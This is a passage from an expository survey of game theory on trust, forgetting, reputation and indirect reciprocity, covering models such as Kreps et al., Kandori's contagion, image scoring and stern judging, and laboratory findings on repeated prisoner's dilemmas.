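Simple counting gives Bob's behavior in rounds 1 and 100 equal weight, which makes sense only if he never changes. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Alice multiplies both of her totals by λ before adding each new result. At λ = 1 she forgets nothing, and at λ = 0 only the latest result counts. One of their examples has 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. The table works out a similar case for Alice, starting from the prior (1, 1).

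| Forgetting factor λ | Alice's *q* after 25 fair returns | Betrayals in a row that bring *q* below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 26 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 2 |
| 0 | 67% | 1 |

If Alice forgets nothing, Bob's good record can keep her investing through 25 betrayals. If she remembers only the last result and sees Bob's choice in every round, she invests after he shares and holds back after he doesn't. An observer couldn't tell her choices from tit for tat, although she bases them on what she expects Bob to do.

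Forgetting also limits how much evidence can accumulate. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) shows that the total weight of the evidence never exceeds 1/(1 − λ) results, which is ten at λ = 0.9. No run of fair returns can then raise *q* above 11/12, so a player who needs to be 95% sure will never invest. Fast forgetting also makes Alice overreact to bad luck. A partner who shares four times in five is well worth investing in, but he takes only 30 rounds on average to betray her twice in a row. At λ = 0.7, two betrayals in a row are enough to make her stop investing, and in the sequential game she doesn't start again.

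ElSalamouny and colleagues study when forgetting helps by modelling a partner who moves between hidden states, each with its own chance of a good result. They calculate how far off Alice's estimates will be on average, using four states with chances of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0% in their main example. Alice should forget nothing if her partner never changes state or changes in most rounds, because his long-run average is then the best guide. Forgetting helps when he stays in one state for a while and then moves to another, but the best λ depends closely on how often he moves. If Alice forgets too fast, she judges him on a handful of results, while if she forgets too slowly, she mixes his present state with earlier ones. A fixed history length is a cruder version of the same compromise, since it gives full weight to the last few rounds and none to the rest.

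If Alice let evidence fade as time passed, and not only when new results came in, *q* would drift back to her prior and no further. Forgetting would therefore not end her distrust if she was suspicious to begin with.

### A selfish partner with a reputation to protect

So far Bob has had fixed habits, or habits that changed by chance. But a selfish Bob who knows that Alice is watching may share to look like someone who shares. Game theorists describe this by giving Bob a type, which is either selfish or something better, such as a reciprocator or an honest trader. His reputation is the probability that other players give to the better type.

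Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, used this idea to explain why people often cooperate in games with a known last round, where backward induction predicts constant defection. In their model, both players see every move, know the number of rounds and simply add up their points. Alice thinks there is a small probability ε that Bob can only play tit for tat, and that otherwise he is selfish, like her. Kreps and his coauthors prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit, which depends on ε and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so the players cooperate in nearly all of a long enough game.

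The proof starts from the fact that if Bob ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player wouldn't, Alice knows that he is selfish, and both defect from then on. Alice can test him at little risk by cooperating until he first defects and then defecting for good. With *n* rounds left and the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, she earns *n* points more than she would from mutual defection if Bob is a tit-for-tat player, and loses at most 1 point if he isn't. If ε is 10%, the test is worthwhile whenever more than nine rounds remain.

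A selfish Bob can therefore expect a long period of cooperation as long as he doesn't reveal that he is selfish, and defecting would gain him only one point. With these payoffs, he is certain to imitate tit for tat while more than 2 + 8/ε rounds remain, which is 82 rounds when ε is 10%. In a thousand-round game, the players cooperate for at least the first 900 or so, excluding equilibria where both would do better in another equilibrium. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so defection may start much later.

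During this time Alice learns nothing about Bob's type, because both types behave the same way. She still thinks it 90% likely that he is selfish, yet she confidently expects him to cooperate in the next round, relying on his incentives rather than his character. This is trust as defined earlier, since a single defection would destroy her expectation.

Kreps and his coauthors show that cooperation can survive even when she knows for certain that Bob is selfish, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. He keeps cooperating in the hope of fooling her, and she plays along because she benefits.

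The effect of doubt depends on what the players suspect about each other, though. If Alice suspects only that Bob enjoys mutual cooperation, and he knows that she is selfish, both defect in every round. Even a Bob who enjoys mutual cooperation won't cooperate in the last round with a partner who is sure to defect, so backward induction still applies. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate in the last round if Alice had cooperated in the round before. If each suspects the other of enjoying mutual cooperation, they may cooperate until near the end, but they may also never start. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat version in the laboratory and concluded that it predicts behavior well.

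### Reputations that fade

Bob can protect his reputation in that model because Alice sees every move. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that reputations don't last when players see only noisy signs of what a partner did. In its model, one long-lived player, such as a restaurant owner, serves a stream of customers who each come once. Customers can't see how much care he takes. They see only a public signal, such as whether a meal was good, and a meal can turn out good or bad whether or not he took care. The owner is either a type who always takes care or an ordinary owner who would rather save the effort. If taking care is not in his interest within a single round, and the signals would reveal his level of care in the long run, customers almost surely eventually learn that an ordinary owner is ordinary.

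To see why, suppose an ordinary owner always took care. Customers who expected this would blame a bad meal on chance and think no worse of him. But then he would lose nothing by cutting corners. So he must cut corners at least some of the time, and after many meals customers can tell from the average quality that he is an ordinary owner.

A strong reputation makes this worse, because one bad result barely lowers it. If a careful kitchen makes good meals 90% of the time and a careless one 60%, a bad meal lowers a diner's confidence that the kitchen is careful from 99% to only 96%. A diner who started at 50% would drop to 20%.

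When customers can see the owner's actual choices, one lapse exposes him, so he can have reason to keep up a reputation forever. Even with noisy signals, a reputation can be very valuable while it lasts. Cripps and colleagues cite Fudenberg and Levine's earlier proof that a very patient owner's average payoff, measured from the start of the game, is close to what he would earn if he could commit to taking care. They suggest that for a reputation to last, something has to keep renewing customers' doubt about the owner's type, such as an occasional change of type.

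### Reputations that are built and then spent

Short records also keep partners uncertain about who they are dealing with. Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, study a long-lived player who meets a new partner every round. Each partner sees only the player's last few moves. Suppose the record covers three rounds and the player, Bob, has just cheated. The next three partners can see this and know that he is an opportunist. They still trust him, and more so as the bad entry gets older, because he is rebuilding his record and would waste the effort by cheating too early. The fourth partner, the one Bob is tempted to cheat, sees three clean rounds and can't tell him from an honest player. These periods of rising trust are the "reputation bubbles" of the title. Partners who know that Bob is an opportunist profit from them at the expense of later partners who don't.

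A complete record would expose Bob permanently after the first time he cheated. With a short record, his partners keep losing the evidence against him, so he can always recover and his reputation keeps its value. An earlier version, *Limited Records and Reputation* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2009), establishes a minimum for the long-lived player's equilibrium payoff at every point in the game, not just at the beginning.

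Players also exploit their reputations for reasons other than short records. Pei (2018) analyzes a repeated trust game in which every type of seller gains by betraying buyers, though some gain more than others. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, reputations are "built and milked gradually".

If his partners' memory is too short, Bob has no reason to build a reputation. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games* considers partners who look up a random sample of past rounds and are less likely to find older ones. When the chance of finding a round falls quickly enough with its age, the long-lived player chooses whatever gives the highest immediate payoff.

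The payoffs of the simultaneous trust game illustrate how long a memory must be to deter betrayal. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that Alice holds back whenever she remembers a betrayal. Bob gains 10 points by betraying her once. To win her back, he must then share while she holds back, which earns him 2 points a round instead of 10. If Alice remembers one round, he loses 6.4 points on average while winning her back, so he does better to betray her. If she remembers two rounds, he loses 11.5 points on average, so he does better to keep sharing.

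## How does reputation sustain cooperation between strangers?

Tit for tat and grim trigger work because the victim of a defection will probably meet the defector again. When partners change every round, Bob risks nothing by cheating Alice unless other players punish him, which they can do without knowing who he is.

### Punishing whoever comes next

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each player knows only what happened in their own games. Each player cooperates until a partner defects and from then on defects against everybody, because players can't recognize each other and so can't single out a cheat. Defection spreads through the community and eventually gets back to the player who started it.

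Suppose four players meet in random pairs every round and play for the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If Bob defects against Alice in round 1, he earns 3 points, and both defect from then on. They have a one in three chance of meeting again in round 2. Otherwise, each defects against one of the other two players, and everybody defects from round 3 on. At δ = 0.8, Bob can expect 8.5 points in total, compared with 10 if he had kept cooperating. The threat deters him whenever δ is at least 0.69, whereas two fixed partners using grim trigger need a δ of only 0.5.

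The threat is more remote in a large group because the number of defectors can at most double each round. In a population of a thousand, defection takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone, and at δ = 0.8 only 13% of games last that long.

Victims may also be unwilling to punish. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, considers a player who meets a defection in the first round. She knows that at most one other player has switched to defecting, so nearly everyone she could meet next is still cooperating. If she defects, she gains a little at once but speeds up a collapse that will hurt her later, so she may prefer to accept the loss and keep cooperating. Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that cooperating with a defector causes a very large loss, so that she defects to protect herself. As the group grows, this loss has to become implausibly large. Even when the strategy is an equilibrium,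 a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, dealt with much of this by adding amnesties. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. Frequent amnesties weaken Bob's reason not to cheat, but they make his victims more willing to punish, because they lose less from a collapse that may soon end. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player is indifferent between cooperating and being the first to defect. Once somebody has defected, another defector does less to spread defection, because some of the players he would cause to defect would have done so anyway. A player who has seen a defection therefore strictly prefers to defect.

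Very patient players don't need the random number. They can treat the game as, say, a hundred separate games played in rotation, so that a defection in one has no consequences until a hundred rounds later. This softens the punishment in much the same way.

Ellison concludes that contagious punishment "need not be extraordinarily fragile", and it does survive occasional accidents, but it works less well when some players never cooperate. Pei explains that after an amnesty, a player who has met many defections may conclude that the population is full of such people and see no point in cooperating again. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that with a few of these "bad apples" in a large group, cooperation fails if partners can't talk to each other and the square root of the group's size is far greater than the number of rounds players expect to play. If partners can talk, cooperation can be sustained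 when the expected number of rounds is far greater than the logarithm of the group's size. For a million players, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 14.

The strategy also depends on the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains immediately by punishing. In a trust game, a buyer cheated by one seller has no immediate reason to refuse the next, who is probably still honest. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz in which the cheated buyer stops buying only after a long period of honest trade, followed by a planned period in which every seller cheats. By then she believes that distrust has spread widely, so her own refusal will change little.

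In all these equilibria, Alice learns something about the community from a defection but nothing about Bob in particular, so she can't trust one stranger more than another.

### Image scoring

With records, players can punish the cheats specifically. Kandori's second main result is that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if every player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

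In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a simple label of this kind, image scoring. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes it, a player's reputation depends on whether the player helped others in the past, not on whether those others deserved it. Players play the donor game, in which helping has a cost *c* to the donor and gives the recipient a benefit *b*. In the simplest version, the label is good if the player helped last time and bad if not. A discriminator helps everyone except players whose label is bad.

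Suppose that everyone else is a discriminator, that all players give and receive once per round, and that each donor sees the recipient's label with probability *q* and otherwise assumes that it is good. If Alice refuses to help, she saves *c*. If there is another round, her next partner sees her bad label with probability *q* and refuses her, which costs her *b*. Helping therefore pays when

δ*q* > *c*/*b*

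which is the condition that *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives. In a very long game δ is close to 1, and the condition becomes *q* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, players in a long game must see more than a third of the labels for cooperation to last. If they see only a quarter, Alice saves 1 point by refusing to help and loses 0.75 on average, so she does better by refusing everyone. At δ = 0.8, players need to see at least 42% of the labels.

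Alice doesn't need any memory of her own for this, because the label records past behavior. If she trusts anyone, she trusts later donors to look at her label and reward her for it. She isn't exactly trusting her recipient, who has no move to make and so can't let her down.

Refusing to help a cheat can leave a discriminator worse off than helping him. Suppose that *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.8, and that donors always see the label. Carl has a bad label because he has just refused to help somebody. Alice has a good label, and it is her turn to help Carl or refuse him. A discriminator would refuse. That would save Alice 1 point, but her own label would turn bad and her next partner would refuse her, so she would lose 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points on average. A selfish Alice would therefore help Carl, giving up 1 point to keep her good label.

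Changing the numbers doesn't solve this problem. Alice's calculation is the same whether her recipient is good or bad, so whenever labels give her a reason to help good recipients, they give her the same reason to help cheats, and once everyone helps cheats, cheats face no penalty.

Mistakes cause a second problem. Suppose Alice refuses someone by accident. Bob sees her bad label and refuses her, so his label turns bad, while she helps him and becomes good again. Carol then refuses Bob, and the bad label keeps passing from player to player, much as two tit-for-tat players pass a defection back and forth. If players sometimes fail to help by accident but never help by accident, bad labels can only accumulate. Later theorists, including Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, showed that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when players make such errors.

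### Records that list only actions

A longer or more detailed record of Alice's own actions would not solve the first problem. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) prove this for all first-order records in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*. With such a record, defecting harms Alice's future equally whoever her partner is. She will therefore defect on defectors and cooperate with cooperators only if defecting gains her more in the current round against a defector than against a cooperator. In the donor game, defecting saves her *c* either way. Clark and colleagues conclude that in games like this, the only strict equilibrium, meaning one where every player would lose by deviating, is for everyone to always defect.

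Two ratios measure the temptation to defect relative to R − P, the extra payoff from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is *g* = (T − R)/(R − P), and the loss from cooperating with a defector is *l* = (P − S)/(R − P). If T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0, both ratios equal 1. Cooperation needs *l* to be greater than *g* when *g* is below 1, and greater than *g* + *g*² when *g* is 1 or more. The table applies these conditions to a few sets of payoffs.

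| T, R, P, S | *g* | *l* | Can first-order records support cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3, 2, 1, −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No |
| 3, 2, 1, −1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2.5, 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

When payoffs are favorable, players who expect to live long and whose records contain few errors can sustain nearly full cooperation. The result also rules out equilibria in which two partners defect on each other when both would do better by cooperating. Firms that compete on price tend to have favorable payoffs, while firms that compete on quantity usually don't.

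When *g* is 1 or more, as in the third row, cooperation requires some players to have records that lead them to cooperate even with partners who are about to defect on them. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. They are close to losing their reputation and must avoid another recorded defection. Because they defect so rarely, fewer players end up as permanent defectors, which leaves more cooperative partners for everyone else.

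*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, a 2019 paper by Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, argues for first-order records despite these limits, because more elaborate systems need information that players may not have. It uses tolerant strategies, in which players overlook a certain number of defections before punishing. According to the 2021 paper, these strategies can sustain only cooperation rates between *g* and *l*/(1 + *l*). With *g* = 0.25 and *l* = 1, for example, players could cooperate at most half the time.

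Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion about the same kind of record. He found equilibria in which players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the donor game with *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.8, suppose donors always help recipients with good labels and help 58% of those with bad ones. A bad label then lowers Alice's expected future payoff by 0.8 × 3 × 0.42 ≈ 1 point, which is what she saves by refusing to help. She therefore does equally well by helping or refusing, whether she meets Carl or someone with a good label.

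The method works in any prisoner's dilemma if δ is high enough. Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, gives the threshold as the larger of *g*/(1 + *g*) and *l*/(1 + *l*), which is 1/3 in this example. A record of the last action is enough in the donor game, but no record of fixed length is enough in games where *g* and *l* differ.

The weak point is that players have no reason to consult the record when all their choices are equally good for them. Awaya (2014), in *Community enforcement with observation costs*, points out that Takahashi's result disappears if looking up a partner's past reduces a player's payoff even slightly, although letting players talk can restore cooperation. So whether first-order records can support cooperation in the donor game depends on whether one expects indifferent players to do their part. Clark and colleagues don't, and theirs seems the safer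 assumption for selfish players who have to make any effort to check a record.

### Judging the reason for a refusal

Clark and colleagues show that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if Alice's record also includes what her partners did to her. In their equilibrium, two players in good standing cooperate, and both players defect if either is in bad standing. If Alice's record shows that she and Carl defected on each other, a reader can infer that one of them was already in bad standing. If it shows that she defected while he cooperated, she was at fault. Airbnb comes close to this because users can look up the feedback that their partner's previous partners received, whereas eBay users can't see how those partners behaved.

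Clark and colleagues also find that cooperation becomes easier if players can walk away. Players aren't tempted to leave a good partner when leaving gives them a lower payoff than mutual cooperation. The record therefore doesn't have to distinguish between good and bad reasons for leaving, so avoiding cheats takes less information than punishing them.

In biologists' models, the context is usually the recipient's label. Biologists use "social norm" to mean a rule for deciding who gets a good label after which act. The table shows four norms, using the definitions in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025). The last row comes from the paper's simulations of a hundred players in a donor game where the benefit was five times the cost, everyone agreed on each player's label, and errors occurred 1% of the time.

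| The donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Average cooperation | 51% | 75% | 96% | 24% |

Simple standing and stern judging both fix the flaw in image scoring. Under either norm, when Alice refuses Carl, she saves 1 point and keeps her good label, so punishing him is in her interest. The two norms differ in how they label people who help cheats. Under simple standing, unconditional cooperators always look good, so they can become common and allow defectors to invade. Stern judging gives them a bad label whenever they help a cheat, which probably explains its higher score. Shunning does badly because anyone who meets a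 bad recipient gets a bad label, whatever they do.

A norm can also depend on the donor's own label. Such a norm labels the donor good or bad in each of eight cases (two possible labels for each player and two possible acts), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible norms. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined these norms systematically and identified eight, now known as the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation despite errors. In all eight, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the donor's own label, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. These rules settle five of the cases. The other three can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning.

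According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, all eight norms are stable if players always see the labels and δ > *c*/*b*, which means δ > 1/3 when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1. In the paper's simulations, agents who started as unconditional defectors learned to cooperate under each norm. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) have since characterized all the stable norms for public labels, including norms for games with several kinds of error or with costly punishment.

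Groups need a stricter rule than pairs. In a public goods game, a player can't help the good members and refuse the bad ones, because everyone shares the pool. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* reports that the most robust norms for three players share the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt", meaning that a good player contributes if both of the others are good and withholds if exactly one of them is bad. These 128 norms stayed stable with a 2% error rate, even when contributing to the pool increased its value by only 10%.

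However, groups may not recover if too many players start with bad labels. This happens with 12 of the 128 group norms. Nearly everyone ends up with a bad label, because players need partners with good labels to clear their own, and hardly any are left. In two-player games, the share of good labels settles at the same level wherever it starts.

### When players judge for themselves

Higher-order norms can be hard to apply because each judgment may depend on earlier ones. Whether Alice was right to refuse Carl depends on whether Carl was bad, which may depend on whether somebody he refused was bad, and so on. If each agent has a single public label, nobody needs to trace this history to judge Alice. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that Ohtsuki and Iwasa in effect assumed a central authority that watches everybody and assigns the labels.

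If players keep their own lists, they will sometimes misperceive what others do, and under most of these norms one error leads to others. Suppose Carol mistakenly believes that Dan refused to help a good player. Her opinion would be harmless if she didn't have to act on it, but she refuses to help Dan when they meet, thinking this is justified. Everyone else still considers Dan good, so they mark her as bad.

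Under stern judging it is easy to calculate how far this goes. Two observers who agree about a recipient will agree about the donor, and two who disagree about the recipient will disagree about the donor, because one of them sees a deserved refusal where the other sees an undeserved one. Old disagreements therefore carry over in full to the next set of judgments, and new mistakes add to them. If each observer misperceives 1% of acts, then after everyone has been through *n* rounds of judgment, two observers who began in complete agreement disagree about a given player with probability

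½ − ½(0.98)²ⁿ

The share of wrong labels is 2% after one round, 17% after ten and 43% after fifty. It eventually reaches 50%, when a label is no more accurate than a coin toss. Someone who always defects then gets a good label half the time, like everyone else, so there is no longer any reason to help.

Image scoring, the simplest norm, is also the least vulnerable to mistakes, because a mistake about Dan affects only his label, and only until he acts again. Pires and colleagues found that a norm close to stern judging led to the most cooperation when labels were public and almost none when they were private. A norm close to image scoring led to moderate cooperation in both cases. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the leading eight stop being stable when players misperceive each other. They also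 found that even when one of the eight does become established, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably.

A public institution can prevent disagreements about players' reputations by keeping one set of labels for everyone. It will still make mistakes, but everyone will share them, so a player who acts on a wrong label won't look like a cheat. Cooperation then depends on the institution being honest and well informed.

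Gossip can also reduce disagreement between observers, even if it precedes only some of their judgments. In the stern-judging example, if two observers discussed the recipient and reached agreement before half of their judgments, their disagreement would level off at about 4% instead of 50%. If they did so before only one judgment in ten, it would level off at about 15%. These figures assume that the observers gossip truthfully.

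Generosity is less promising here than in direct reciprocity. Observers can be generous by sometimes giving a good label to someone who deserves a bad one, and donors can be generous by sometimes helping a recipient with a bad label. If each observer forgives one bad act in ten at random, two observers who saw the same bad act will disagree about it 18% of the time, so forgiveness adds to the disagreement it was meant to reduce. Under stern judging, generous donors damage their own reputations, because helping a recipient with a bad label earns the donor a bad label.

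Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, propose finer judgments instead. If observers keep a running score and call a player bad only when it falls below a threshold, one misperceived act need not change their opinion of a player with a good history. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, also widen the choice of norms, by letting observers judge with some randomness and revise their opinion of the recipient as well as the donor.

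### Own memory or public record?

Direct reciprocity uses evidence Alice collected herself, which is usually reliable but only useful if she meets the same partner again. A public record is useful with every partner, provided people can see it and it is mostly accurate.

The donor game gives a rough idea of where each works. Suppose each player meets one of *m* possible partners at random in every round, and all of them play tit for tat with each partner separately. Defecting on Alice saves Bob *c* and costs him *b* the next time they meet, if they ever do. Working out the chance of that, cooperation pays as long as

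*m* ≤ (*b*/*c* − 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further rounds Bob can expect. Image scoring has no such limit on the number of partners but needs δ*q* > *c*/*b*. The table compares the two for *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.

| δ | Most partners that memory alone can support | Share of labels donors must see, with any number of partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 37% |
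| 0.99 | 198 | 34% |

Memory may be enough in a village where people deal with each other for years, but it almost certainly isn't in a city or an online market, where even a patchy record is better. The last column favors image scoring, since it covers only the incentive to help good recipients and leaves out the problem of punishing bad ones. Punishment is less of a problem for tit for tat with a fixed partner, because the victim of a defection remembers why she retaliated.

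Errors in the record make cooperation harder to sustain. If a label is wrong with probability *e*, helping improves Alice's chance of a good label by only 1 − 2*e*, and the condition becomes δ*q*(1 − 2*e*) > *c*/*b*. At δ = 0.8, with every label visible, the record no longer sustains cooperation when more than 29% of the labels are wrong. *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity* (Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) cites two earlier simulation studies in which players could fake their own reputations or misrepresent other players'. Players in those studies tended to ignore outside information once it became unreliable.

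Schmid and colleagues argue that simulations make direct and indirect reciprocity hard to compare, because they often pit simple strategies against complicated ones and their results hold only for the chosen parameters. They instead use a model they can solve exactly, which extends the theory behind Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies to indirect reciprocity. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) takes the comparison beyond the donor game. This is useful because the donor game is a special case in which refusing to help saves the same amount whatever the partner does.

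Players can use both kinds of evidence. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, each player decides whether a partner is in good standing by weighing their own dealings with the partner, the partner's dealings with others, and how other people have recently treated the player. Relying on the last of these is generalized reciprocity, and Kandori's contagion strategy is an extreme form of it.

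## What do experiments with people show about memory and reputation?

In theory, memory and public records give selfish players a reason to cooperate but don't guarantee that they will. In the laboratory, people use memory well when they keep the same partner. They do much worse when partners change every round, and a record of the new partner's past often helps only a little.

### Learning to cooperate with one partner

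Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan ran the first experiment with a random ending in 1978. People played a programmed opponent in only one prisoner's dilemma game at each value of δ, the probability of another round. Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation from 19% to just 36%.

Later experiments found a much larger effect because people played many games, usually with a new partner in each. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, to estimate how often people would have cooperated in the first round with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. Those payoffs are equivalent to 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5 on the scale used here.

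| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's result | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a person's first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

About half of people cooperate at the start of their first game, and δ makes little difference. This early cooperation looks like a disposition people bring with them. With experience, they learn to defect when games are short and to cooperate when games are long.

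Experience also makes people behave more as equilibrium theory predicts. By the fifteenth game, participants cooperated in 17% of first rounds when cooperation could not be an equilibrium and in 53% when it could. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium.

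But 53% is well short of full cooperation. One reason is that a player who is willing to cooperate doesn't know whether her partner is. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will use grim trigger with probability *p* and will otherwise always defect, and that she is choosing between the same two strategies. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.8, she expects these totals:

| | Bob uses grim trigger | Bob always defects |
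|---|---|---|
| **Alice uses grim trigger** | 10 | 4 |
| **Alice always defects** | 7 | 5 |

Grim trigger gains her 3 points if Bob uses it too and loses her 1 if he doesn't, so she should choose it if *p* is at least 1/4. The threshold would be 2/3 at δ = 0.6 and 1/9 at δ = 0.9.

Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" when a player who thinks their partner is equally likely to choose either of two strategies should choose the cooperative one. By the fifteenth game, people cooperated in 63% of first rounds when cooperation was risk dominant and in 20% when it wasn't. Cooperation was high only when it was the better choice even for players with very little confidence that their partners would cooperate.

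In one treatment, cooperating with a defector was equivalent to a payoff of −7 instead of 0. At δ = 0.75, cooperation was still an equilibrium, but a player had to be 80% sure that her partner would cooperate before trying it, and very few people cooperated.

People also seem to revise their confidence with experience. If their partner cooperated in the first round of one game, they were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next, usually with a different partner. Playing a game that lasted 15 rounds instead of 5 raised cooperation in the next game by about 6 points. They learned nothing about their new partner from either experience, so they were probably learning about the other participants in general and about how much cooperation pays.

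### How people use what they remember

A cooperation rate alone doesn't reveal a player's strategy, so researchers either infer strategies from many games or ask people to write out in advance what they would do in each situation. The table shows Dal Bó and Fréchette's results from the second method, with payoffs equivalent to 4.57, 2, 1 and −0.86. At these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.72.

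| δ | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Tit for tat, but defecting first | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 6% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Across the studies in the survey, three strategies (always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat) accounted for most play in 15 of 17 treatments. All three need at most one round of memory. Win-stay lose-shift, which does well in simulations, was never common. Unconditional cooperators were also rare, so most people who cooperated with a fixed partner were prepared to stop if that partner defected.

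People use longer memories when they can't be sure what their partner did. In several experiments where a player's move sometimes came out wrong or was misreported to the partner, strategies that track more than whether to cooperate or punish next rose from about 15% of play to 51%. Some people, for example, used a version of grim trigger in which they punished only after two or three bad results in a row. This fits the theory, because one bad result may be an accident but several in a row probably aren't. But Ma and others reported in 2021 that people cooperated most when their memory was limited, so a longer record isn't always better for people, and the same is true of some language models.

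Information about a partner's past moves may not increase cooperation if it is too unreliable. Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama had people play at δ = 0.967, with each player receiving a private signal of the partner's last move. When the signal was right 90% of the time, first-round cooperation was 78%, and people cooperated 51 percentage points more often after a signal that the partner had cooperated than after a signal that the partner had defected. When it was right 60% of the time, first-round cooperation was 44% and the difference was only about 17 points. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that people would have cooperated about 43% of the time in a single round with the same payoffs, so the chance to remember and respond seems to have added almost nothing when the signal was 60% accurate.

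Anna Dreber and her coauthors tested whether this cooperation is mostly kindness by comparing it with behavior in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give a stranger who has no say. Generous people cooperated more only in repeated games where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium. Most participants said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens tested the same question by letting people choose one move to play if the round was the last and another if it wasn't. People defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated there even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Most players seem to have relied on the future of the relationship rather than on their partner's good character. That can still be trust in the sense used here, because a defection would change what they expected.

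### Changing partners

In Kandori's contagion strategy, a player who meets one defector then defects against everyone, and this threat can sustain cooperation among strangers. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested whether people would use a strategy like this. They ran 28 sessions with 344 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Payoffs were 30, 20, 10 and 0 cents, ten times those used here, and δ was 0.9. In most sessions, 14 students either kept one partner for a whole game or got a random new partner every round. Contagion could sustain full cooperation in either case.

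When partners were matched at random, some groups got no information about each new partner. Others saw either the partner's last move or the average payoff of both players in the partner's last round.

| Cooperation rate in groups of 14 | First round of the first game | All rounds | Second half of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same partner for a whole game | 48.2% | 54.9% | 63.4% |
| New partner every round, no record | 42.9% | 7.5% | 4.5% |
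| New partner, average payoff shown | 51.8% | 17.6% | 16.6% |
| New partner, last move shown | 42.9% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

Cooperation did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the groups in the first round. It then grew among students who kept their partners and nearly disappeared among those who didn't. Making the groups smaller did little to help randomly matched students cooperate. In groups of six, students cooperated 50.5% of the time with fixed partners and 14.9% with random ones, even though a defection should take much less time to get back to the person who started it than in a larger group.

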